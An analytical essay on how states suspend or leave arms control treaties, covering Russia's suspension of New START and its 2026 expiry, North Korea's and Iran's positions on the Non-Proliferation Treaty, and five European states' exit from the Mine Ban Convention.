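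Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February 2023 and stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) cites a newspaper report that American officials had thought he might announce a complete withdrawal. The Russian law on the suspension took effect a week after the speech, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications that day.

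The Russian Foreign Ministry promised that Russia would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It said Russia could reverse the suspension if the United States made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation". Putin's own conditions were more specific. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

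Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, concludes that Russia kept the treaty formally alive to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine. If so, the attempt failed. Suspension also had a military advantage for Russia, which could close its bases to inspectors while the United States stayed within the limits. Withdrawal would have freed the United States from the warhead limit after three months, and the United States had more room to add warheads. Two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that if both countries loaded their missiles and bombers fully, both strategic forces would roughly double and the United States would have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia.

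### The legal argument

New START has no clause on suspension. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, concluded that it did not permit Russia's suspension. But the general law of treaties allows suspension on some grounds even if the treaty does not mention it. Russia claimed two of them: a fundamental change of circumstances and a material breach by the United States.

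To argue that circumstances had changed, the Russian Foreign Ministry cited the treaty's preamble, in which the two countries had spoken of mutual trust and "indivisible security". It said that the United States was now seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", and that Russia would never have signed the treaty without those principles. Gottemoeller and Brown replied that American aid to Ukraine did not affect the treaty's basis or transform Russia's obligations under it. They have the better argument. If bad relations were enough to justify suspension, few arms control treaties would survive the periods when governments most need them. Russia's promise to keep to the numerical limits also showed that it could still perform the treaty's main obligation, and the change it complained of followed from its own invasion of Ukraine.

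The claim of material breach had a firmer legal basis, since Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the injured party suspend a two-party treaty, but it depended on disputed facts. A country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. Russia complained that it could not confirm the American conversions of 56 launchers for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. In March 2023 the American total of launchers and bombers was exactly at the limit of 800, so any launcher or bomber wrongly removed from the count would have put the United States over it.

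The United States answered that it had exhibited the converted weapons and that Russia was free to examine them. Russia had made the complaint for years and still agreed to extend the treaty, so the conversions were probably not its main reason for suspending it. Russia could also have pursued the matter in the joint commission, but it was refusing to attend the meetings.

No court considered the dispute. Because the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, the Convention's three-month wait did not clearly apply between the two countries. According to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023), in 2007 Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons. The United States refused to recognise that suspension, but its refusal made no material difference to what Russia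 did.

Even a lawful suspension could have lasted a long time. The Convention does not limit the length of a suspension or which obligations it may cover, according to the Fordham International Law Journal article.

### The American countermeasures

The Biden administration declared Russia's suspension legally invalid, so in its view Russia still had to carry out the whole treaty. It then began to withhold the same kinds of information that Russia was withholding. Some Republican senators introduced a bill that called for leaving New START, and the United States could have responded as it had in 2019, when it suspended the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on the same day.

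International law permits such countermeasures, in which a state withholds something it owes to push another state into compliance, if they are proportionate and reversible. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four, which the table shows alongside Russia's actions.

| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
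| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Stopped admitting inspectors on 1 June 2023 |
| Data every six months | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Notifications about missiles and launchers | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
| Data from missile test flights | Refused to discuss the exchange | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
| Meetings of the joint commission | Refused from November 2022 | Proposed an emergency meeting in March 2023 |
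| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |
| Numerical limits | Promised to keep to them | Kept to them |

In May 2023 the United States published its own totals anyway, including 1,419 deployed warheads. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549, one below the treaty's limit. A small increase would have exceeded it, and satellites were unlikely to detect the change.

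American assessments became less certain as the last Russian data grew older. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) said that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, and did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security. Russia repeated its promise in December 2024 but declined to discuss the American concerns.

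Critics wanted a harder response. NIPP (2025), the research institute that published Dodge's defence of the ABM withdrawal, argued that the United States would be better off without arms control until it was more serious about punishing violations. Gottemoeller and Brown did not think the suspension had jeopardised American supreme interests. The milder policy did not bring Russia back into compliance, but withdrawal would have removed the limits in response to, at most, a small excess. Both countries' forces apparently stayed close to the treaty's limits while it lasted.

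### Expiry on a known date

The suspension lasted until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the date set by the 2021 extension. In June 2023 the United States offered talks without preconditions on what should follow the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian specialists, thought such talks would have a more solid basis if the treaty were back in full force. Johnson recounts in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that Russia rejected an American proposal for such talks in December 2023, citing the conflict over Ukraine. The United States also wanted China to take part, while Russia wanted to include Britain and France.

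A new treaty would have faced trouble in Washington too. The Senate had approved the first START treaty by 93 votes to 6 and the Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0, but New START had passed with only a few votes to spare. Johnson thought a successor would probably fail there. He proposed that the United States keep to New START's limits on its own after the treaty expired, even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. Informal observance had a precedent in 1977, when the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would keep to the limits of a 1972 agreement on missile launchers after it expired.

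On 22 September 2025, Russia proposed that both countries observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. As a political promise, this would not have needed a Senate vote, but it would not have restored inspections. The Arms Control Association says that the United States did not respond. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) says that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. The accounts differ on whether the United States answered, but it did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired with no agreed substitute.

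Two days later Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a future agreement. When those six months ended in early August, Kommersant reported that the two sides were not in talks and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

It is hard to know what either country has done with its warheads since February 2026, because neither has to declare its total any more and Russia last did so in 2022. Russian officials have mostly blamed the United States for the lack of limits. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), a Russian state media report from July, says Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said Washington had declared itself ready to use its spare nuclear capacity. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia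 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

The two governments discussed the subject again in November, but set no new limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November at which the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, so the American wish to include China could delay any replacement for New START by years.

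### What the other party can plan for

If Russia had withdrawn in February 2023, the United States would have known that the limits would end in May, and could have used the three months to decide how many warheads to add. The suspension gave it one week before the data stopped and no date for any later change. For almost three years, American planners had to allow for the possibility that Russia would keep to the limits as it had promised, exceed them slightly or, though this was never very likely, return to full compliance. Eurasia Review's *Russia Suspends Its Activities Relating To New START Treaty* cites the Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich, who concluded from the conventional forces treaty and the INF Treaty that governments cannot revive an arms control treaty after suspending it.

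The parties had far more warning of expiry, five years from the extension, but they did not reach a new agreement. Under a treaty with no end date, a government that wants to be free of the limits has to give notice and explain why. With a fixed term, which some proposals for AI agreements also include, a government that wants the limits to continue needs the other side's consent. When New START expired in 2026, the United States became free to deploy more warheads without having to claim that anything had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, would have continued after 1936 if no party had given notice.

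## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea's exit and Iran's threat

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is meant to stop nearly all of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas New START limited weapons that both parties already had. A state that leaves the NPT may therefore become a new nuclear power. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and it tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. Iranian politicians have threatened many times to withdraw too, but Iran had not given notice by late November 2026.

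### What a member can build before it leaves

The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

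The right to civilian technology covers most of what a weapons programme needs. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to less than 5 per cent, the usual level for power reactors, or to about 90 per cent, the level used in weapons. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. Bunn and Timerbaev note that a member enriching uranium only for peaceful purposes does not violate the treaty as governments have long interpreted it. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, take part in a joint enrichment company with Britain.

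A member of the treaty can build the plants, train the engineers and accumulate the nuclear material under inspection, then give three months' notice of withdrawal. The standard inspection agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the treaty, so inspectors lose their rights on the same day the state's ban on nuclear weapons ends.

The United States took more than two years after leaving the ABM Treaty to field its first interceptors, but a country leaving the NPT may have much less work left before it has a weapon. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran was probably one or two weeks away from being able to produce enough material for a weapon. Turning that material into a usable bomb would have taken longer, by most estimates between a few months and more than a year. The NPT's three-month notice period is long compared with the time Iran needed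 to produce the material, but not compared with the time it needed to build the bomb.

### North Korea's first notice

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement did not enter into force until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to see more sites near the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korea refused. On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board backed the inspectors, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

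In its notice, North Korea cited two events: Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the inspectors' alleged lack of impartiality. It did not offer to admit inspectors during the three-month notice period, although the treaty still bound it.

On 1 April the IAEA board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. China would not agree to an order. A history hosted by the United Nations records that on 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, only "to invite" North Korea to comply. The United States instead negotiated directly with North Korea. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it for as long as it considered necessary, and to accept normal inspections at the seven sites it had declared.

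The crisis returned in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor and so destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. Bunn and Timerbaev recount that Defense Secretary William Perry was presenting President Bill Clinton with a case for using force when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. Carter said that its leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to negotiate. (They place the call in 1993, but Carter made his visit in June 1994.)

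The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. According to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit organisation, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors under IAEA monitoring and to remain a party to the NPT. In return, an international consortium was to build it two power reactors of a less worrying type by 2003, and the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil. North Korea's notice had led the United States to negotiate within three months, but reaching a settlement took another sixteen months. North Korea could still threaten to leave the treaty throughout the talks because it had only suspended its notice.

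### The claim that one day remained

In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped supplying North Korea with oil, and North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December and that they left four days later.

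On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal", according to Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*. It said it was also free of its inspection agreement and had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "at this stage". RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that North Korea's earlier threat to leave had won concessions on energy. This time North Korea wanted a non-aggression pact with the United States.

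In 2003, North Korea argued that all but one day of its notice period had passed in 1993, before it suspended its withdrawal. It said it was now lifting the suspension, so its membership would end on 11 January.

The NPT has no provision for suspending a withdrawal notice. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it must then start a new notice period if it wants to withdraw. North Korea could answer that it had only suspended its notice, but that is hard to reconcile with its 1994 promise to remain a party. Its claim that it needed to give only one more day of notice also defeated the purpose of the notice period, because the months that passed in 1993 gave other governments no time to respond to an exit in 2003.

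The claim also meant that North Korea had to rely on the reasons it gave in 1993. In 2003 it complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike, but the 1993 notice had mentioned neither. Bunn and Timerbaev judge the original reasons inadequate. Team Spirit was one of many such exercises and had nothing to do with the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice whom Joyner quotes, similarly argued that the state of war on the peninsula and the American nuclear arsenal were not extraordinary events, because both existed before North Korea joined the treaty.

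Bunn and Timerbaev's claim that biased inspections would have been unrelated to the treaty's subject matter is less convincing, because the treaty works through inspections. North Korea's complaint failed because North Korea had little evidence of bias and the inspectors had good grounds for suspicion.

Lawyers and governments have disagreed about when, or whether, North Korea left the treaty. Masahiko Asada, as described above, dates the exit to 10 April 2003. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reports that Japan still considered North Korea bound because it had not followed the proper procedure. In 2005, G8 leaders called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it might still be a member.

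Asada's date is the most workable. It gives the other parties the three months' notice the treaty requires, and it does not keep a state bound forever because of a mistake in its withdrawal letter.

### Why no one settled its status

The NPT has no body that can rule on membership. The Security Council could have acted on any threat to peace, but China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, wrote that 10 April passed with little diplomatic response.

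The treaty's members met in Geneva later that month. To avoid a debate on whether North Korea should have a seat, the Hungarian chairman, László Molnár, took charge of its nameplate, and later meetings also avoided the question. Accepting the exit would have released North Korea from its promise not to build nuclear weapons and suggested that one day's notice was enough. If members had rejected it, they would have had to decide what to do about a member openly working on a bomb. Leaving the matter open let the five governments negotiating with North Korea (the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea) ask it to return without agreeing on whether it had left. The usual count of 191 members still includes North Korea.

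### From exit to the first test

North Korea restarted its reactor within weeks. It also had about 8,000 used fuel rods, unloaded in 1994 and stored under IAEA seals. By its own account, it had finished extracting the plutonium from them by mid-2003. It had therefore produced much of the material for its first weapons while it was a treaty member. In February 2005 it said it had nuclear weapons, and it tested one on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after announcing its exit.

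The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test. Resolution 1718 banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods and equipment for nuclear and missile programmes, and froze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes. It also demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal", which again left open whether the country was still a party to the treaty. The Council had done nothing comparable when North Korea announced its withdrawal. Ahlström, writing before the test, found that the exit had brought no negative consequences.

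The sanctions grew much harsher after further tests, and by the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped the country's oil imports. The sanctions did not reverse the programme. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another freeze but had to leave in 2009. It reported that North Korea had carried out six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads by November 2021. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions.

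In 2003 many specialists feared that other states would follow North Korea out of the treaty. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned that the exit could trigger further defections and lead other states in the region to seek nuclear weapons. No other state has announced its withdrawal since.

### Attempts to make leaving costlier

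Ahlström, who studied both exits, notes that the United States left the ABM Treaty because its plans would have violated the treaty, while North Korea left the NPT after it had already broken the rules. Most of the reform proposals that followed were meant to stop a violator from keeping what it had gained as a member.

A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that inspectors immediately check the compliance of any state that gives notice of withdrawal, and that the Security Council order the inspection if necessary. The European Union wanted everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes to stay under inspection and in peaceful use after it left. It also wanted to require the departing state to freeze imported equipment so that it could later be dismantled or returned to the supplier. Japan urged exporters to include in their contracts a right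 to have exports returned, and the United States wanted the Security Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal.

The treaty's 2005 review conference considered all these ideas but adopted none, because it reached no agreement on any matter of substance. Its members did not even agree on how free a state was to leave. The American delegation described withdrawal as a sovereign right while proposing greater consequences for states that withdrew. Russia favoured "political measures" that would increase a state's responsibility for its decision, but opposed any revision of the treaty's terms.

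On 24 September 2009, at a summit chaired by President Barack Obama, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state that withdrew remained responsible for violations it had committed as a member. It encouraged exporters to demand a right to recover nuclear material and equipment if the buyer left its inspection agreement, and urged them to require that inspections of those exports continue afterwards.

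The resolution did not order exporters to do either. The Council can impose binding duties on every UN member when it acts against a threat to peace, but most governments would have resisted using that power to rewrite the terms of nuclear trade. The Council also promised only to discuss a withdrawal notice quickly, and any permanent member could still veto a response, as China had been ready to do in 2003.

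The other legal routes are no easier. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party with a seat on the IAEA's board. It then binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to stay free to leave could decline to ratify it. Review conferences work by consensus, and at the 2010 conference the parties again failed to agree on penalties for withdrawal. Many states without nuclear weapons saw the proposals as a new burden on them when the nuclear powers had been slow to disarm.

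Some exporters have nevertheless acted alone. American law requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to take back its exports if the buyer tests a weapon or ends its IAEA inspection agreement.

A supplier's right to reclaim nuclear equipment and materials would have done little about North Korea. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor in the 1960s, but Bunn and Timerbaev describe how North Korea later learned to mine uranium, build its own reactors and separate plutonium. A requirement for continued inspections would have formally covered those facilities. But North Korea already had a 1977 inspection agreement that applied to particular facilities and did not depend on NPT membership, and the inspectors still had to leave in December 2002. Both measures would work best against a state that relied on foreign reactors and fuel, and such a state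 would already have good reasons to stay in the treaty.

### Iran under attack

People worried that Iran might leave the treaty well before the recent wars. Bunn and Timerbaev discussed the possibility in 2005. Joyner quotes a former deputy foreign minister who wrote in 2012 that Iran might have "no choice but to reconsider its membership" if Western governments kept denying its right to enrich uranium. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

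On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement because it had not answered questions about undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The Twelve-Day War severely damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, notes that they mainly struck military sites and Iran's leaders this time, and that Iran and the United States had been negotiating just before the attack.

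Members of Iran's parliament responded to each shock with bills to leave the treaty.

| Date | Background | Step in parliament | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IAEA finding and Israeli attack | Fast-track exit bill | Parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA instead |
| September 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | A committee finished a draft, after members had submitted about 15 | No date for a debate |
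| March 2026 | Second war | Bill to leave the NPT and repeal the law on the 2015 agreement | Parliament was not meeting in person |
| September 2026 | American economic pressure | New fast-track bill | Under study |
| November 2026 | Lull in the fighting | Nine bills pending | Awaiting a decision by Iran's leaders |

Iran's first bill to leave the treaty came two days after the first Israeli strikes. A member of parliament presented it as a legal countermeasure (Shafaq News' *Exit on table*, 2025). The next day, the foreign ministry said more cautiously that the proposal was still in preparation (ThePrint's *Iran says parliament is preparing bill to leave nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). In July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran later readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites, but as of April 2026 it had not let them into any of its enrichment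 plants.

In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the "snapback" clause in the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that it saw "no reason why Iran should remain a member" of the treaty (Adnkronos, 2025). A parliamentary commission finalised a draft on withdrawal, but parliament had yet to decide on it (Eghtesad Online, 2025). In November, after another critical IAEA resolution, a member of the committee told Iranian media that a final decision could come within days (Iran International), but Iran did not leave.

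*Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the bill of 28 March 2026 would also have supported new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. The Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would have to approve any such law. A month later Iran took part in the treaty's review conference in New York, where its ambassador asked members to reaffirm an absolute ban on attacking inspected nuclear facilities. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026) accuses the United States and its allies of breaking the treaty but does not threaten to leave it.

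PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that the next bill reached the board in September. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave the treaty because more senior officials had ruled it out, according to the Egyptian news outlet Veto Gate (2026). He added that he thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could be damaging.

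Nine bills were pending by 9 November, according to the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az (2026). On 23 November the chairman of the committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament could pass one urgently as soon as the country's leaders agreed. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) also reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had said Iran might leave if the war resumed.

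In a fuller quotation published by Haqqin (2026), Azizi said parliament's role would be to give the responsible officials "legal cover". That description is fair, because registering bills does not start the three-month notice period under international law. A notice signed by Iran's foreign minister would be enough.

### A countdown to an attack

When a party leaves a treaty such as the INF Treaty, the other side can use the notice period to prepare its own missiles. If Iran announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its opponents would have less need to arm themselves in response, since the United States has nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly does. They might instead use the time to try to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

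Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the first war, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further, and the IAEA has been unable to verify where much of it is. In DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the agency, expects other governments to interpret a notice of withdrawal as a sign that Iran wants a bomb or at least the option of one. They would then have the three-month notice period to decide whether to attack.

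North Korea's experience gives the argument some support. The United States seriously considered an attack in 1994, while North Korea's withdrawal notice was suspended. In 2003, as American forces gathered to invade Iraq, North Korea claimed to be out of the treaty after one day. A ruling party commentary that March said the country had to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq". Giving the full three months' notice would have been riskier, but this does not show that North Korea claimed a one-day exit because it feared an attack.

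Staying in the treaty did not protect Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked twice when it had given no notice of withdrawal. Supporters of leaving also blame membership for some of the danger. Mojtaba Zolnouri, a member of parliament, claimed in November that information from IAEA inspections helped to identify targets for possible strikes. Giving notice would probably still increase the risk of attack, because it would give Iran's opponents a deadline and make an attack easier to defend to other governments.

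A government that expects an attack during the three-month notice period has a reason to finish a weapon in secret and announce its exit afterwards, as Ardestani suggested. A longer notice period would strengthen that incentive. It would protect the other parties only if inspectors could see what the state was doing, and Iran has shut them out of the sites that matter most.

### Why Iran might gain more by staying

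In 2012, Joyner described what Iran would gain by leaving the treaty. It would be in the same legal position as Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined, and other governments would lose their main basis for calling its nuclear programme illegal. He thought that Iran could give reasons at least as strong as those the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty. Iran's reasons would be stronger now, after two wars.

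Iran would gain less legally by leaving the NPT now than before September 2025, when Security Council resolutions ordering it to suspend enrichment were restored. Those resolutions apply whether or not Iran belongs to the treaty. Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid, but the United States and European governments would go on enforcing the resolutions' sanctions. Iran would also remain answerable for any violations it committed as a member.

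Shahin Modarres, a security analyst quoted by DW, argues that limited inspections already give Iran the uncertainty it wants, because other governments do not know what remains of its enriched uranium or what it plans to do with it. Leaving the treaty would turn a dispute about compliance into "an explicit declaration of intent". It could also endanger Russia's cooperation at the Bushehr power plant. Russia made a similar choice in February 2023, when it suspended New START instead of withdrawing.

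This ambiguity harms Iran. Sanctions are back in force, and the missing uranium gives its opponents a reason to strike again. But leaving the treaty would solve neither problem, so on balance Modarres has the better case while the fighting remains paused. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) judged in mid-November that the result of the American midterm elections had made another full-scale attack less likely for now. If one came anyway, Iran would have less to lose by leaving.

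Iran's threat to leave the treaty has achieved little. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that talk of leaving is mainly meant to win concessions from the United States and Europe, but the Europeans restored UN sanctions in September 2025 despite three months of such talk. North Korea, by contrast, gave formal notice of withdrawal in 1993, and the United States was negotiating with it before the three-month notice period ended.

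## The Mine Ban Convention: five neighbours leave together

In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland went from a joint recommendation to leaving the Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines, in eleven months. Iran, by contrast, talked for years about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never gave notice. The five states all border Russia, which never joined the convention. Ukraine also wanted to leave, but the convention does not release a state that is at war.

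### An exit that closes in wartime

The convention, often called the Ottawa Treaty after the city where 122 countries signed it, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them. It does not ban mines designed for vehicles or devices that a soldier sets off remotely. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) sets out the main duties. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they may not attach reservations.

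The mine ban applies whatever an enemy does. The governments that joined gave up anti-personnel mines knowing that the United States, Russia and China still had them. The INF Treaty, by contrast, limited two rivals, and each could cite the other's cheating as a reason to stop complying.

Article 20 allows any party to withdraw if it sends a full explanation of its reasons to the other parties, the Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary. The party does not have to claim that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but a state that is then engaged in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. At the negotiations in Oslo in 1997, the United States asked for an easier way out for states whose security was threatened, and the other governments refused.

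The Washington Naval Treaty had the opposite rule, since a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. The naval powers wanted to save money in peacetime, whereas the mine ban is meant to protect civilians during and after wars. A right to leave during a war would have removed that protection when civilians most needed it.

### Lithuania first, then five together

Lithuania had already become the first state to leave a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Lithuania said it had never possessed any, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine it wanted to be free to acquire them. Its parliament voted to leave by 103 to 1 in July 2024, the government gave notice that September, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. The convention has the same six-month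 notice period and wartime rule as the Mine Ban Convention.

Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian Latvian Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* says that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". LRT's *Baltics Poland to exit anti personnel mine ban convention* reports that the ministers promised to remain committed to humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced a similar decision on 1 April.

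Parliament in each of these five countries voted by a wide margin to leave, whereas American presidents left the ABM and INF treaties on their own authority. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) gives the dates when the governments then submitted their withdrawal notices.

| State | Vote in parliament (2025) | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
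| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, 81 to 1 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 25 June, 413 to 15 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The other parties held their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, while all five notice periods were still running. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, and that the final report only expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. The parties imposed no penalty, and Article 20 gave them no power to block a withdrawal.

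### Rebuilding a stock of mines

Finland joined the convention in 2012 and finished destroying its stockpile of one million mines in 2015. Poland destroyed slightly more than one million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Neither country therefore had a stockpile when it left the convention.

The Finnish army now wants to buy an initial million mines for about €100 million. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, its inspector of engineers, said in October 2026 that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. He described two types that Finland had before it joined the convention: a tripwire mine that soldiers fix above the ground, for example to a tree, and a mine that explodes underfoot. Finland hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Finland seeking one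 million land mines as it eyes Russian threat* (2026).

Finland's resumption time will thus be more than two and a half years from the government's announcement, including the six-month notice period. Mikkonen said that work on the purchase began as soon as the exit took effect in January 2026. The notice period delayed Finland because it waited for the period to end before it began preparing. The United States, by contrast, had cleared land in Alaska before it gave notice under the ABM Treaty.

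The convention also slows Finland's efforts to acquire mines, even though Finland has left it. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) explains that Finland has few foreign suppliers because most of its partner countries are still parties and may not make the mines. Among the countries it has bought arms from, the United States, South Korea and Israel are outside the ban. A treaty that forbids its members to produce or transfer a weapon can therefore delay a former member's acquisition of that weapon for years if enough supplier countries remain parties.

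Poland is planning on a larger scale. GeekWeek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reported in July 2026 that the Polish military was consulting manufacturers about deliveries of millions of mines. Belma, from Bydgoszcz, was one of the firms that wanted the work.

Lithuania intended to start producing mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025). That timetable looks optimistic, since Finland was still sounding out its own companies in October. Mikkonen said at the time only that the Baltic states and Poland might be interested in Finnish production. Estonia said in 2025 that it had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. Abramson does not include Estonia or Latvia among the states planning new production.

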